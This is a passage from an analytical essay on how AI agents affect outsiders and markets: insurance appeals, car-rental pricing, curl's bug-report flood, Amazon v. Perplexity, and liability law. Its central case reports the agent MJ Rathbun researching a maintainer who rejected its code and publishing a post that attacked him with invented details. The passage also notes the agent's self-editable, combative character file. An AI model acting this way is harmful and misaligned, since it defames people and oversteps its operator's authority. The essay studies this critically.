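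An appeal tool reduces the patient's work but doesn't shorten the wait for treatment. In the same survey, 43% of people with a denial said it had led to medical debt. Some who appealed said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to a debt collector while the appeal was pending. Insurers could also use AI to reject the additional appeals. Even if appeals increased tenfold, patients would contest only about 3% of the denials in KFF's data, so insurers may feel little pressure to make fewer mistakes.

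### A right to reach a human

The most popular remedy is to let people insist on a human. European data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain serious decisions that a company fully automates. POZ, a health magazine, describes a Pennsylvania bill that would require insurers to have a person make the final decision whenever they use AI.

The Cigna case shows the weakness of a right to human review. A doctor made the final decision on each of those claims, but 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to read a medical file. A useful right would guarantee a reviewer with the time to look at the case and the authority to change the result, which would cost the insurer much more. A human may also be no kinder than an AI, since human debt collectors treated the Chinese borrowers' parents and colleagues badly.

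A right to choose can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the interview experiment to model what happens when employers treat an applicant's choice between a human and an AI interviewer as information about the applicant. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, so an employer might mark down anyone who chose it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that weaker applicants then did worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. When employers ignored the choice, applicants gained and employers lost. A law could require employers to hide the choice from whoever decides on hiring, but the interview recording would reveal it.

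### Duties on the company

Rules can also limit a company's advantages directly. Under American regulations in force since 2021, a debt collector is presumed to break the law if it calls someone more than seven times in seven days about the same debt. This removes much of the benefit of cheap calls, and phone company records can show whether the collector complied. The Chinese lender's AI, which called almost twice a day, would have far exceeded this limit. But the rule mainly covers firms that collect other companies' debts, so it usually wouldn't apply to a lender collecting its own loans.

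Regulating how an agent persuades people is much harder. Labels made little difference in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, and a general ban on unfair persuasion would leave courts to decide which arguments were unfair. A duty to publish data is easier to define, but somebody has to act on it. KFF notes that the federal government has so far not used its figures on denials to oversee insurers. Even so, more precise reasons than "other" could help a patient decide whether to appeal.

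### Free agents for people without one

A free AI agent helps most when the person already has a good case and lacks only the time or knowledge to make it. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with Marketplace plans knew they had a right to an independent appeal. A tool they have to look for won't reach most of the rest. Insurers could be required to link to one in every denial letter, much as some letters already list sources of free legal help.

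Somebody also has to pay for the agent. A charity may run out of money, and a company that offers a free agent may expect to profit from its users in other ways. A government could fund one, but patients in the Medicare trial would then rely on a government-funded agent to challenge a government programme. An independent body with a fixed budget might handle that conflict of interest better.

Having an agent doesn't guarantee equal results. In Project Deal, employees with weaker agents did worse than those with stronger ones. For an insurance appeal, though, a basic agent that finds the right rule and meets the deadline may be nearly as good as an expensive one.

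### People who choose not to use an agent

Some people will refuse an agent even if it is free, perhaps because they don't want to share their medical records or bank details. Whether they lose out depends partly on how companies respond to the people who do use agents.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that AI helped weaker writers tailor their cover letters, so employers could learn less from the letters about who could write well. Applicants who write good letters without AI therefore lose an advantage. Employers may rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as past work, which would favour established workers over newcomers. Applicants who don't use AI may be at a further disadvantage when employers use it to read applications. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the evaluators' preference has nothing to do with the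 candidate's quality.

Consumers without agents could end up paying higher prices. Suppose a car-rental firm charges a low daily rate and makes its profit from an insurance add-on that customers must cancel in advance. If half the customers get agents that always cancel it, the firm may raise the daily rate for everyone. People without agents would then pay both the higher rate and the add-on.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental firms. Renters with an assistant saved $13.70 per day at first, and $8.70 after the firms adjusted their prices. A simpler model had predicted that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 more, but they paid $0.38 more, too little to distinguish from zero. The firms raised their daily rates by $4.40 but also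 cut the fees, so renters without an assistant paid the add-on less often.

The result may not carry over to real customers. The simulated renters read the fine print on more than 80% of days, while at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. Real people without an agent might miss more fees, which would give firms more reason to keep those fees. When Huang and Xiao changed how the firms set fees, people without an agent sometimes paid more and sometimes less.

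People could also lose the option of doing things themselves. If nine customers in ten cancel their subscriptions through an agent, a company may stop paying staff to answer the phone. The remaining customers could still cancel without an agent, but it would be harder.

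## The matplotlib maintainer: an agent harms someone who never dealt with its user

An agent can also harm someone who doesn't use an agent, has made no deal with its user and doesn't know who that user is. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

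While the matplotlib project was considering the code, it was arguably the agent's counterparty. But Shambaugh never agreed to anything that involved an article about his character, so he is more like the neighbour whose car the van blocked in.

### The rejected code and the blog post

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that emptied Summer Yue's inbox the same month. It proposed replacing one Python function with another and reported that this made the operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the request, briefly noting that the task was for human contributors. About half an hour later, according to the blogger DeepakNess, the agent commented "Judge the code, not the coder" on the closed request and linked to its post.

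*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on the agent's blog, lists the steps in between. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's contributions, found at least seven accepted performance improvements, and built its case by contrasting his accepted 25% speedup with its own rejected 36% one. The section headed "What I Learned" includes the phrase "research is weaponizable". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to other maintainers, and collect more incidents to support "AI contributor rights".

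The comparison of speedups left out why the request was closed. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, partly to spare its overstretched volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

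The post's claims about ego and insecurity were speculation. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post also "presented hallucinated details as truth" and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this".

After other maintainers objected, the agent published an apology that began "I crossed a line". The Register reported that someone had taken the original post down, but Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up after the apology. A broken link may explain the difference, because the agent recorded in its log that it had first posted the wrong address.

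### How the story spread

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is only his impression of comments about himself, but it is plausible because reading the post took far less time than checking it.

The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. The site admitted that an AI tool had invented them and retracted the article. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* links to this as a separate incident. Shambaugh was fairly forgiving. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the site had a reputation to repair. When the agent attacked him, he could ask only the agent for a correction.

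### What the operator had asked for

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the post. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and had given it its own virtual machine and accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data but not other people's.

According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, check GitHub for replies and blog often about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent later reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed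 an open-source developer* quotes a rather grudging apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

A file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session, also described the agent's character. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, to push back against humans or AI that tried to "bully or intimidate" it, and to support free speech. It prohibited only leaking private information and being an "asshole". The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added.

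By Desai and Riedl's test, the agent may have had actual authority to publish a post complaining about the rejection, because a human assistant with these instructions could reasonably have believed it was allowed. The assistant would have found it much harder to believe that this covered digging into the reviewer's life and guessing at his insecurities, given the rule against being an asshole.

### Whether anyone ordered the attack

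Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. According to GitHub's data, the agent was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the post eight hours in. The research and the long posts came faster than a person could have produced them, and the posts read like AI writing.

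This is good evidence that software wrote the post, but weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. The speed, style and round-the-clock activity would look the same if the operator had sent one line telling the agent to retaliate. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought at the time that an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post unprompted, but that deliberately getting one to do so would be trivial. The operator could settle the question by publishing the full message history, though an anonymous operator could also edit it first.

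The agent's reasons are even less certain. In its log, it described discrimination and a "counterattack", but people often write this way in online quarrels, and a language model can imitate them without having a grievance. Shambaugh's theory is that the character file made the agent more likely to pick a fight. That seems likely, and someone could test it by giving the same model the same rejection with and without the file's combative lines. But the operator switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which one wrote the post.

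### What an outsider cannot do

A user whose agent misbehaves can at least read its log, withdraw its access or stop paying for it, and she chose the risk and got something in return. Shambaugh had none of these options and had neither chosen the risk nor benefited from it. He had to publicly ask the agent's unknown owner to check on it, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects while he waited.

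He was also unusually well placed to work out what had happened and respond. The agent worked in public, so he could reconstruct most of what it had done. He recognised it as software, knew how OpenClaw worked, had already removed his details from data brokers, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. If a landlord's agent, while checking an applicant, emailed three other landlords and falsely said that she owed rent, she would notice only that nobody offered her a flat. Even an outage can be hard to trace to an agent, as when an Amazon coding agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, a case in Wang and colleagues' collection.

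In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked at what public documents about agents offer people in this position. They chose 63 documents published since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document described particular features of an agent system clearly, described them partly or left them unclear.

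| Feature | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action and get it reviewed | 1 |

Only one document had a clear route to challenge, and it was about designing contestable AI systems in general, not about a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo did not count notice to outsiders separately, but they found that documents often acknowledged effects on customers or colleagues without providing any procedure for them.

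The study measures what documents disclose, so a company may have an appeals process that its engineers never wrote about. One person did most of the coding and nobody else checked it, and Shi and DiFranzo deliberately picked documents with plenty of technical detail. Many were research papers that didn't involve customers. Still, a complaints procedure is of little use to outsiders who can't find it, so the lack of public information is itself a problem.

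Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only four things: what the agent did to them, whose authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible, and how to get a correction. Shambaugh knew the first from the start. He learned part of the second six days later, when the operator came forward anonymously.

### Defamation when nobody read the post

Shambaugh could sue the operator for defamation in an American court. To win, a private person must generally prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him, was at least careless about whether it was true, and damaged his reputation. Calling Shambaugh insecure or prejudiced is probably opinion, which the law protects unless it implies facts that can be proved false. The invented details would be a better basis for a claim, if they damaged his reputation on their own.

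A court could reasonably find the operator careless even though the agent published the post, because the operator had set up the blog, told the agent to write on it often and told it not to ask before replying to people. The operator would answer that nobody could have foreseen an attack like this from a bug-fixing program, but that answer is less convincing for the days after the agent reported the reaction. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, says that someone who knowingly and unreasonably leaves defamatory material on property they control can be liable for its continued publication. The rule comes from cases about things like writing on a wall, and how far it applies to websites is unsettled.

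If the court decided that Shambaugh was a public figure in the debate over AI contributions, he would have to prove that the defendant knew the statements were false or seriously doubted them. An operator who never read the post is very unlikely to have doubted it. Operators would therefore be safer under this standard the less they supervised their agents, when the law should encourage supervision.

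In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. One reason was that the only person who saw the answer had not believed it. The ruling is a limited guide to Shambaugh's case because the agent's post was public and, by his estimate, persuaded many people.

Shambaugh couldn't easily sue GitHub, because federal law gives websites broad immunity for what their users publish. The agent's operator might claim the same immunity, but it covers only content that another person or entity provided, and the agent is probably neither.

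To win a negligence claim, Shambaugh would have to show that the operator owed him a duty of care and caused his loss by breaching it. That would be hard, because American courts seldom award damages for carelessness that harms only someone's reputation, feelings or income. An outsider would have a stronger negligence claim if an agent had damaged her property.

### Whether a principal answers for an act nobody ordered

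If the operator had hired a human employee for this job, the fact that nobody ordered the attack would not be a complete defence. An employer is liable for wrongs, sometimes including deliberate ones, that employees commit within the scope of their work. An employee who attacked a reviewer on the company's blog to get the company's code accepted would probably be within that scope, but one who used the blog to attack a former partner over a private grievance would not.

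This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent. It depends partly on whether the employee intended to serve the employer, and software may not have intentions. It also applies only to employees, and in DeMott's view an AI agent is not legally an agent. The court would then have to decide whether the operator was careless in using a tool. Shambaugh would need to prove that carelessness from messages that only the operator has.

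He would also have to find the operator. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub or an email provider to identify the account holder. Courts usually require some evidence of a valid claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. Few people would pay a lawyer to do this over a blog post, particularly if the defendant might be a student with no money.

### The case for strict liability

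Under strict liability, the operator would pay for the harm an agent causes even if they had been careful. Many American states already apply this rule to dog bites. The person harmed wouldn't need to prove what the operator typed, and operators couldn't avoid liability by leaving an agent unsupervised, even if they benefit from doing so.

Strict liability also affects whether people run an agent at all. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents generally in 1980. A hypothetical agent is worth $15 a month to its operator. Even with reasonable care, it has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of doing $20,000 of harm to an outsider, an average of $20 a month. If the operator is liable only for carelessness, it will keep the agent running, even though outsiders lose more on average than the operator gains. Strict liability would make the operator pay for all the harm, so switching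 the agent off would be the better choice.

The US Constitution probably rules out strict liability for an attack like the one on Shambaugh, though. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. Strict liability could still cover deleted files or damaged equipment. For false statements, a legislature might instead presume that the operator was careless if no human had read what the agent published about a named person, and let the operator prove otherwise.

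### The reply that developers could prevent more

The operator's instructions were fairly tame, and thousands of people could write something similar without expecting trouble. Developers are better placed than operators to know how their models will act on such instructions. They can train a model not to write personal attacks, which protects everyone with one change. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write this kind of post when asked through their websites. OpenClaw's makers could also require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person. OpenClaw's standard character file already told agents to have opinions and to edit the file themselves.

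But developers may see too little to prevent every harm. Looking up a programmer's past contributions and drafting an essay against gatekeeping are harmless on their own. The operator spread the work over several companies' models so that no company saw all of it. Someone can also run an open model at home, where its developer sees nothing. OpenClaw is free software, so making its contributors pay for every misuse might end the project without compensating many victims.

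The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, makes companies strictly liable for defective software. It would do little for someone like Shambaugh, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not damaged reputations, and it exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

It seems best to let the outsider claim compensation from the operator, who chose to release the agent and leave it unsupervised. The operator could then recover some of the money from the developer if the product was defective. This way, the outsider doesn't have to work out which of several models wrote the offending sentence. Some operators won't be able to pay, and compulsory insurance might solve that problem for businesses but hardly for hobbyists.

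All of this depends on finding the operator. Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that would let people trace an agent to its owner. GitHub told The Register that it allows automated accounts if the account holder has a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. GitHub didn't say whether the holder has to answer complaints, and The Register got no reply from the address linked to the agent's account.

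GitHub could require each agent's operator to provide a contact who responds. It could keep the operator's name private, pass on complaints, and suspend the agent if nobody replied within a day. That would have given Shambaugh a way to stop the agent on the second day without identifying its operator. This rule wouldn't catch an agent that uses an ordinary account and passes for a person, and it would give operators a new reason to disguise their agents. Shambaugh knew to reject MJ Rathbun's code because its website described it as an AI agent.

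## Bug reports and shopping sites: the costs when many agents pursue their users' goals

MJ Rathbun harmed Scott Shambaugh with a single blog post. Most things agents do for their users, such as asking a firm for a price, are harmless individually and become a burden only when thousands of agents do them. When people had to write or phone, the effort limited how many questions they asked. With an agent, asking takes almost no effort, but answering may still take someone ten minutes.

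Economists call this congestion. Each extra user slows things down for everyone else, as on a busy road. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make markets more efficient by cutting the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to create new problems, including congestion.

### Twenty quotes for one van

In a hypothetical example, a town has 20 van firms, and 100 customers need a van each week. A firm's owner spends ten minutes on each quote and values her time at $30 an hour, so a quote costs her $5. Asking more firms helps a customer find a van of the right size on the right day, but each extra quote helps less than the one before.

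A customer who phones the firms herself spends 12 minutes on each call, and she values that time at $4. Making three calls instead of one costs her another $8 and gets her a van worth $15 more to her. Going from three calls to ten would cost another $28 for a gain of only $7, so she stops at three. An agent can ask all 20 firms at no cost to her, and she gains a little from every request.

| Firms each customer asks | Value to the customer | Cost of the firms' time | Net gain for all 100 customers and the firms |
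|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $5 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $30 | $15 | $1,500 |
| 10 | $37 | $50 | −$1,300 |
| 20 | $40 | $100 | −$6,000 |

(The last column leaves out the customers' own time, which an agent saves.)

When every customer requests 20 quotes instead of three, the customers together gain $1,000 and the firms lose $8,500. Each firm now writes 100 quotes a week for about five jobs. A considerate customer who told her agent to stop at three would give up $10 and barely reduce any firm's workload.

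The firms would probably not tolerate this for long. They might raise their prices or stop answering emails, including those that customers write themselves. They might also let software write the quotes, which would remove most of the cost. Automating replies is much harder when they require expert judgement, as replies to reports of security flaws do.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program that moves data across the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles contain copies of it, so a flaw in it can expose a great many people. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report security flaws. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development.

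For several years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, long and confident accounts of flaws that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

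Even if every report took just three people half an hour each, the team would have spent about 10 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports were valid, and 30 hours when 5% were. The average reward had been about $1,220, so a one-in-20 chance of getting it was worth about $61 to the sender. An invented report had far worse odds, but a chatbot could write one in a minute.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On January 31, 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

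### Accurate reports, and more of them

The invented reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept growing. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports had recently been arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, and for a while in October it got about ten a day.

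It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because AI tools were also getting better. In December 2025, while the bounty was still running, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce. But it seems clear that ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports for long.

Accurate reports can take more work than bad ones. The team could often dismiss an obviously worthless report in minutes, but a plausible one needs investigation. Some of that work is wasted because several people run similar tools and report the same bug. People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI, but he replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. In *curl up 2026 summary*, he describes spending nearly all his days on security reports and says that his wife had expressed concern about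 his working hours for the first time.

The reports have also done much good. By May, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw, the first that curl had disclosed since 2023. The project had published 45 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-September and 24 more in October, and Stenberg's December 5 newsletter listed another 19 awaiting release. curl therefore differs from the van example, where the total loss clearly exceeded the gain. One serious flaw fixed in time could justify thousands of hours of work. But most of that work falls to a handful of people, though the benefit is spread across billions of devices.

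The benefit per report may also be falling. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg describes what happened when curl signed up for free scans by Anthropic. One email on November 5 reported 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg considers the problems rather theoretical, because AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever run into, and may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Anthropic sent 25 more in early December, all rated low, and the team postponed them until after its next release.

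To share the work, curl made all reports of low and medium severity public on October 26. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this will give attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, so the flood of reports now also puts curl's users at slightly greater risk.

The change seems to have brought in help. By late November, more than 200 people had contributed code, more than in any previous year, and many had used AI. AI can therefore reduce the work of handling reports as well as sending them. But Stenberg still has to review the newcomers' work, which takes more of his time than before.

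### Job applications and short stories

Employers are similarly flooded with applications. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting an average of 11,000 job applications a minute on LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since people also apply more when jobs are scarce. Extra applications may produce some better matches, but they don't create more jobs. Much of the benefit to one applicant therefore comes from getting a job that another would have gotten.

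By February 20, 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld had received about 500 machine-written stories that month, alongside roughly 700 by people. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had to stop accepting submissions for a few weeks, even from writers who had never used AI.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A large company can do more than a magazine to keep agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The courts have to decide whether the user's permission is enough when Amazon has refused access.

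Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human shopper to get past Amazon's technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened its income from advertising and upselling.

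On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the losing company had kept using Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon.

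The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of people who use agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision covers only the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, on the facts before the court, and that Perplexity may still be liable on other grounds. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling was still in place on September 10. The case now goes back to the lower court.

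Treating the agent as a tool fits DeMott's view of agency law and has the same drawback for users, who become responsible for what the tool does. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could presumably close the account of a customer who uses Comet, or even sue her.

The law professor Eric Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. If every website could set legally binding conditions of entry, people might accidentally break the law on an ordinary day. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

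The decision also makes a rather odd distinction. If an agent's browser runs on its maker's servers, as Operator's did, its access might count as the maker's and therefore be illegal, even though it would load the same pages and put the same strain on Amazon.

An older case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), dealt with that strain directly. A company's program searched eBay so often that its requests made up about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. eBay could easily cope with that, but the judge reasoned that if he allowed it, others would do the same until eBay's customers could no longer get through. He banned the program as a form of trespass. In 2003 California's highest court made such claims harder to win by requiring evidence of actual or threatened damage to the computer system. A site might struggle to provide such evidence against any single shopper's agent.

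### Who should decide whether an agent may enter

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to ask who should decide whether someone may use an agent in her own account. In the model, the user, the agent's maker and the platform each invest in making agents work well, then divide the gains according to how much the deal depends on each of them.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agent would create gains of $18 and cost its maker $7 to build. If the platform can refuse it entry, the deal needs all three parties, so each gets $6. The maker would lose $1, so it doesn't build the agent, a problem economists call hold-up.

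If the platform can't refuse, the user and the maker split the $18, so the maker gets $9 for the $7 it spends. But if the agent also does $12 of harm to other people, perhaps by exposing their data, the maker has no reason to spend the $1 that would prevent it. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which a platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

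| Who decides | Maker's profit | Harm to others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | No agent built | $0 | $0 |
| The user | $2 | $12 | −$1 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | $1 | $0 | $10 |

The ranking depends on the numbers. If the harm were only $2, letting the user decide would work almost as well as certification, without the need to run a scheme. If the certificate cost another $2, the maker would again build nothing, and a volunteer project such as OpenClaw could easily end up in that position. Zhang and Xu accept that the best rule varies. They favour users more where agents create much of the value, and platforms more where other people's privacy is at stake, as on a social network. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate the effects in any real dispute.

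Pattison and colleagues start from the user's rights instead. They argue that if a shopper may compare prices on Amazon, her agent needs no separate permission, because she is only using it to do what she is already entitled to do. They want a strong presumption against blocking such agents. They also expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that only the wealthy can now afford, such as that of a broker or personal assistant.

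The argument is persuasive if the agent does roughly what its user would have done, but weaker if the agent does it far more often. A site that lets people browse may be relying on their getting tired, and it hasn't obviously agreed to let each customer check 10,000 prices an hour. Zhang and Xu's certified agents would have to respect limits on how fast they send requests. But those limits don't restrict the number of agents, so a site could still be overwhelmed by agents that all follow the rules.

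### Charging people to ask

A fee makes people take account of the work their requests cause. If each van firm charged $5 per quote, a customer's agent would stop at three, the best number for everyone combined. But the customer who phones would also pay the fee. She already spends $4 of her time on each call, so she would now ask only one firm. A limit of three quotes per customer would avoid this.

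| Rule | Customer with an agent asks | She gains | Customer who phones asks | She gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 firms | $40 | 3 firms | $18 |
| $5 per quote | 3 firms | $15 | 1 firm | $6 |
| No more than three quotes | 3 firms | $30 | 3 firms | $18 |

Stenberg has rejected a fee for reporting flaws in curl. He points out that charging people in many countries is complicated, complaints and refunds would create more work, and some people with real flaws to report would stay away.

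With a refundable deposit, which sounds fairer, curl would have to decide which reports earn a refund. If it refunded reports of any genuine problem, Anthropic would have got back 41 of its 45 deposits, and the deposit would have done little to discourage trivial findings. If it refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities, a volunteer who reported an ordinary bug in good faith would lose money. At $20 a report, Anthropic could easily afford to lose 40 deposits, but a student might not risk one.

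Ending a bug bounty works like charging a fee for reports, and honest researchers lose money too. The bounty's most successful researcher, Harry Sintonen, had earned $29,620 from 25 valid reports by the time Stenberg published the figures. A company that sets its own entry fee for agents on its shopping site could also set it high enough to keep out a competitor's agents.

### Identity checks and quotas

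Bans failed at curl because people could come back under new names. Verified identities, perhaps using the credentials that Pattison and colleagues suggest, would make a ban last. They would not stop a sender who is willing to be identified, as Anthropic was. They would also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a flaw that her company wants to hide. Clarke decided against identity checks for Clarkesworld because the services cost too much and did not cover every region, so requiring them would have effectively banned writers from whole countries.

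Quotas burden people without agents less, because they rarely send enough to reach the limit. In October, curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two. Stenberg wrote in his October 24 newsletter that this applies whether or not people use AI, and that he wants them to finish each change properly before sending more. The limit mainly slows prolific contributors, including good ones.

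In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one scientist submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few scientists had ever submitted more than six in a year, so the limit doesn't affect most of them.

But a quota works only if someone can count what each person sends. curl and the NIH can do this because they see everything that a person sends them. Each van firm sees just one request from each customer, and would not know that she had also asked 19 others. Only a shared booking site could enforce a limit of three, which would give it considerable power over the firms. A quota per person also needs some check on identity, or people could get round it with a second account.

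### Agents that hold back

An agent could consider the burden it puts on other people without any outside rule. Gabriel and colleagues' report for Google DeepMind describes cases like the van quotes as collective action problems. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but each person gains by carrying on. Assistants might help by negotiating for their users and making commitments that others can trust.

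A developer could set its agents to ask only three firms by default, unless the user wants more. This default could cover millions of people, including all the van customers who would never have agreed on a limit among themselves. Customers without agents would lose nothing and might find it easier to get an answer.

But a competitor could advertise an agent that asks all 20. Its users would each be $10 better off, so a considerate developer might lose customers until other developers followed its example. A user might also reasonably object if her agent held back without telling her, especially if she were looking for a job rather than a van.

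It is easier to ask agents for restraint when the user loses nothing by it. If a van firm publishes its prices and free dates, an agent can read them without taking up the owner's time. Agents could also avoid sending the duplicate bug reports that waste so much of the curl team's time, since curl's minor reports are now public and an agent can search them before filing its own.
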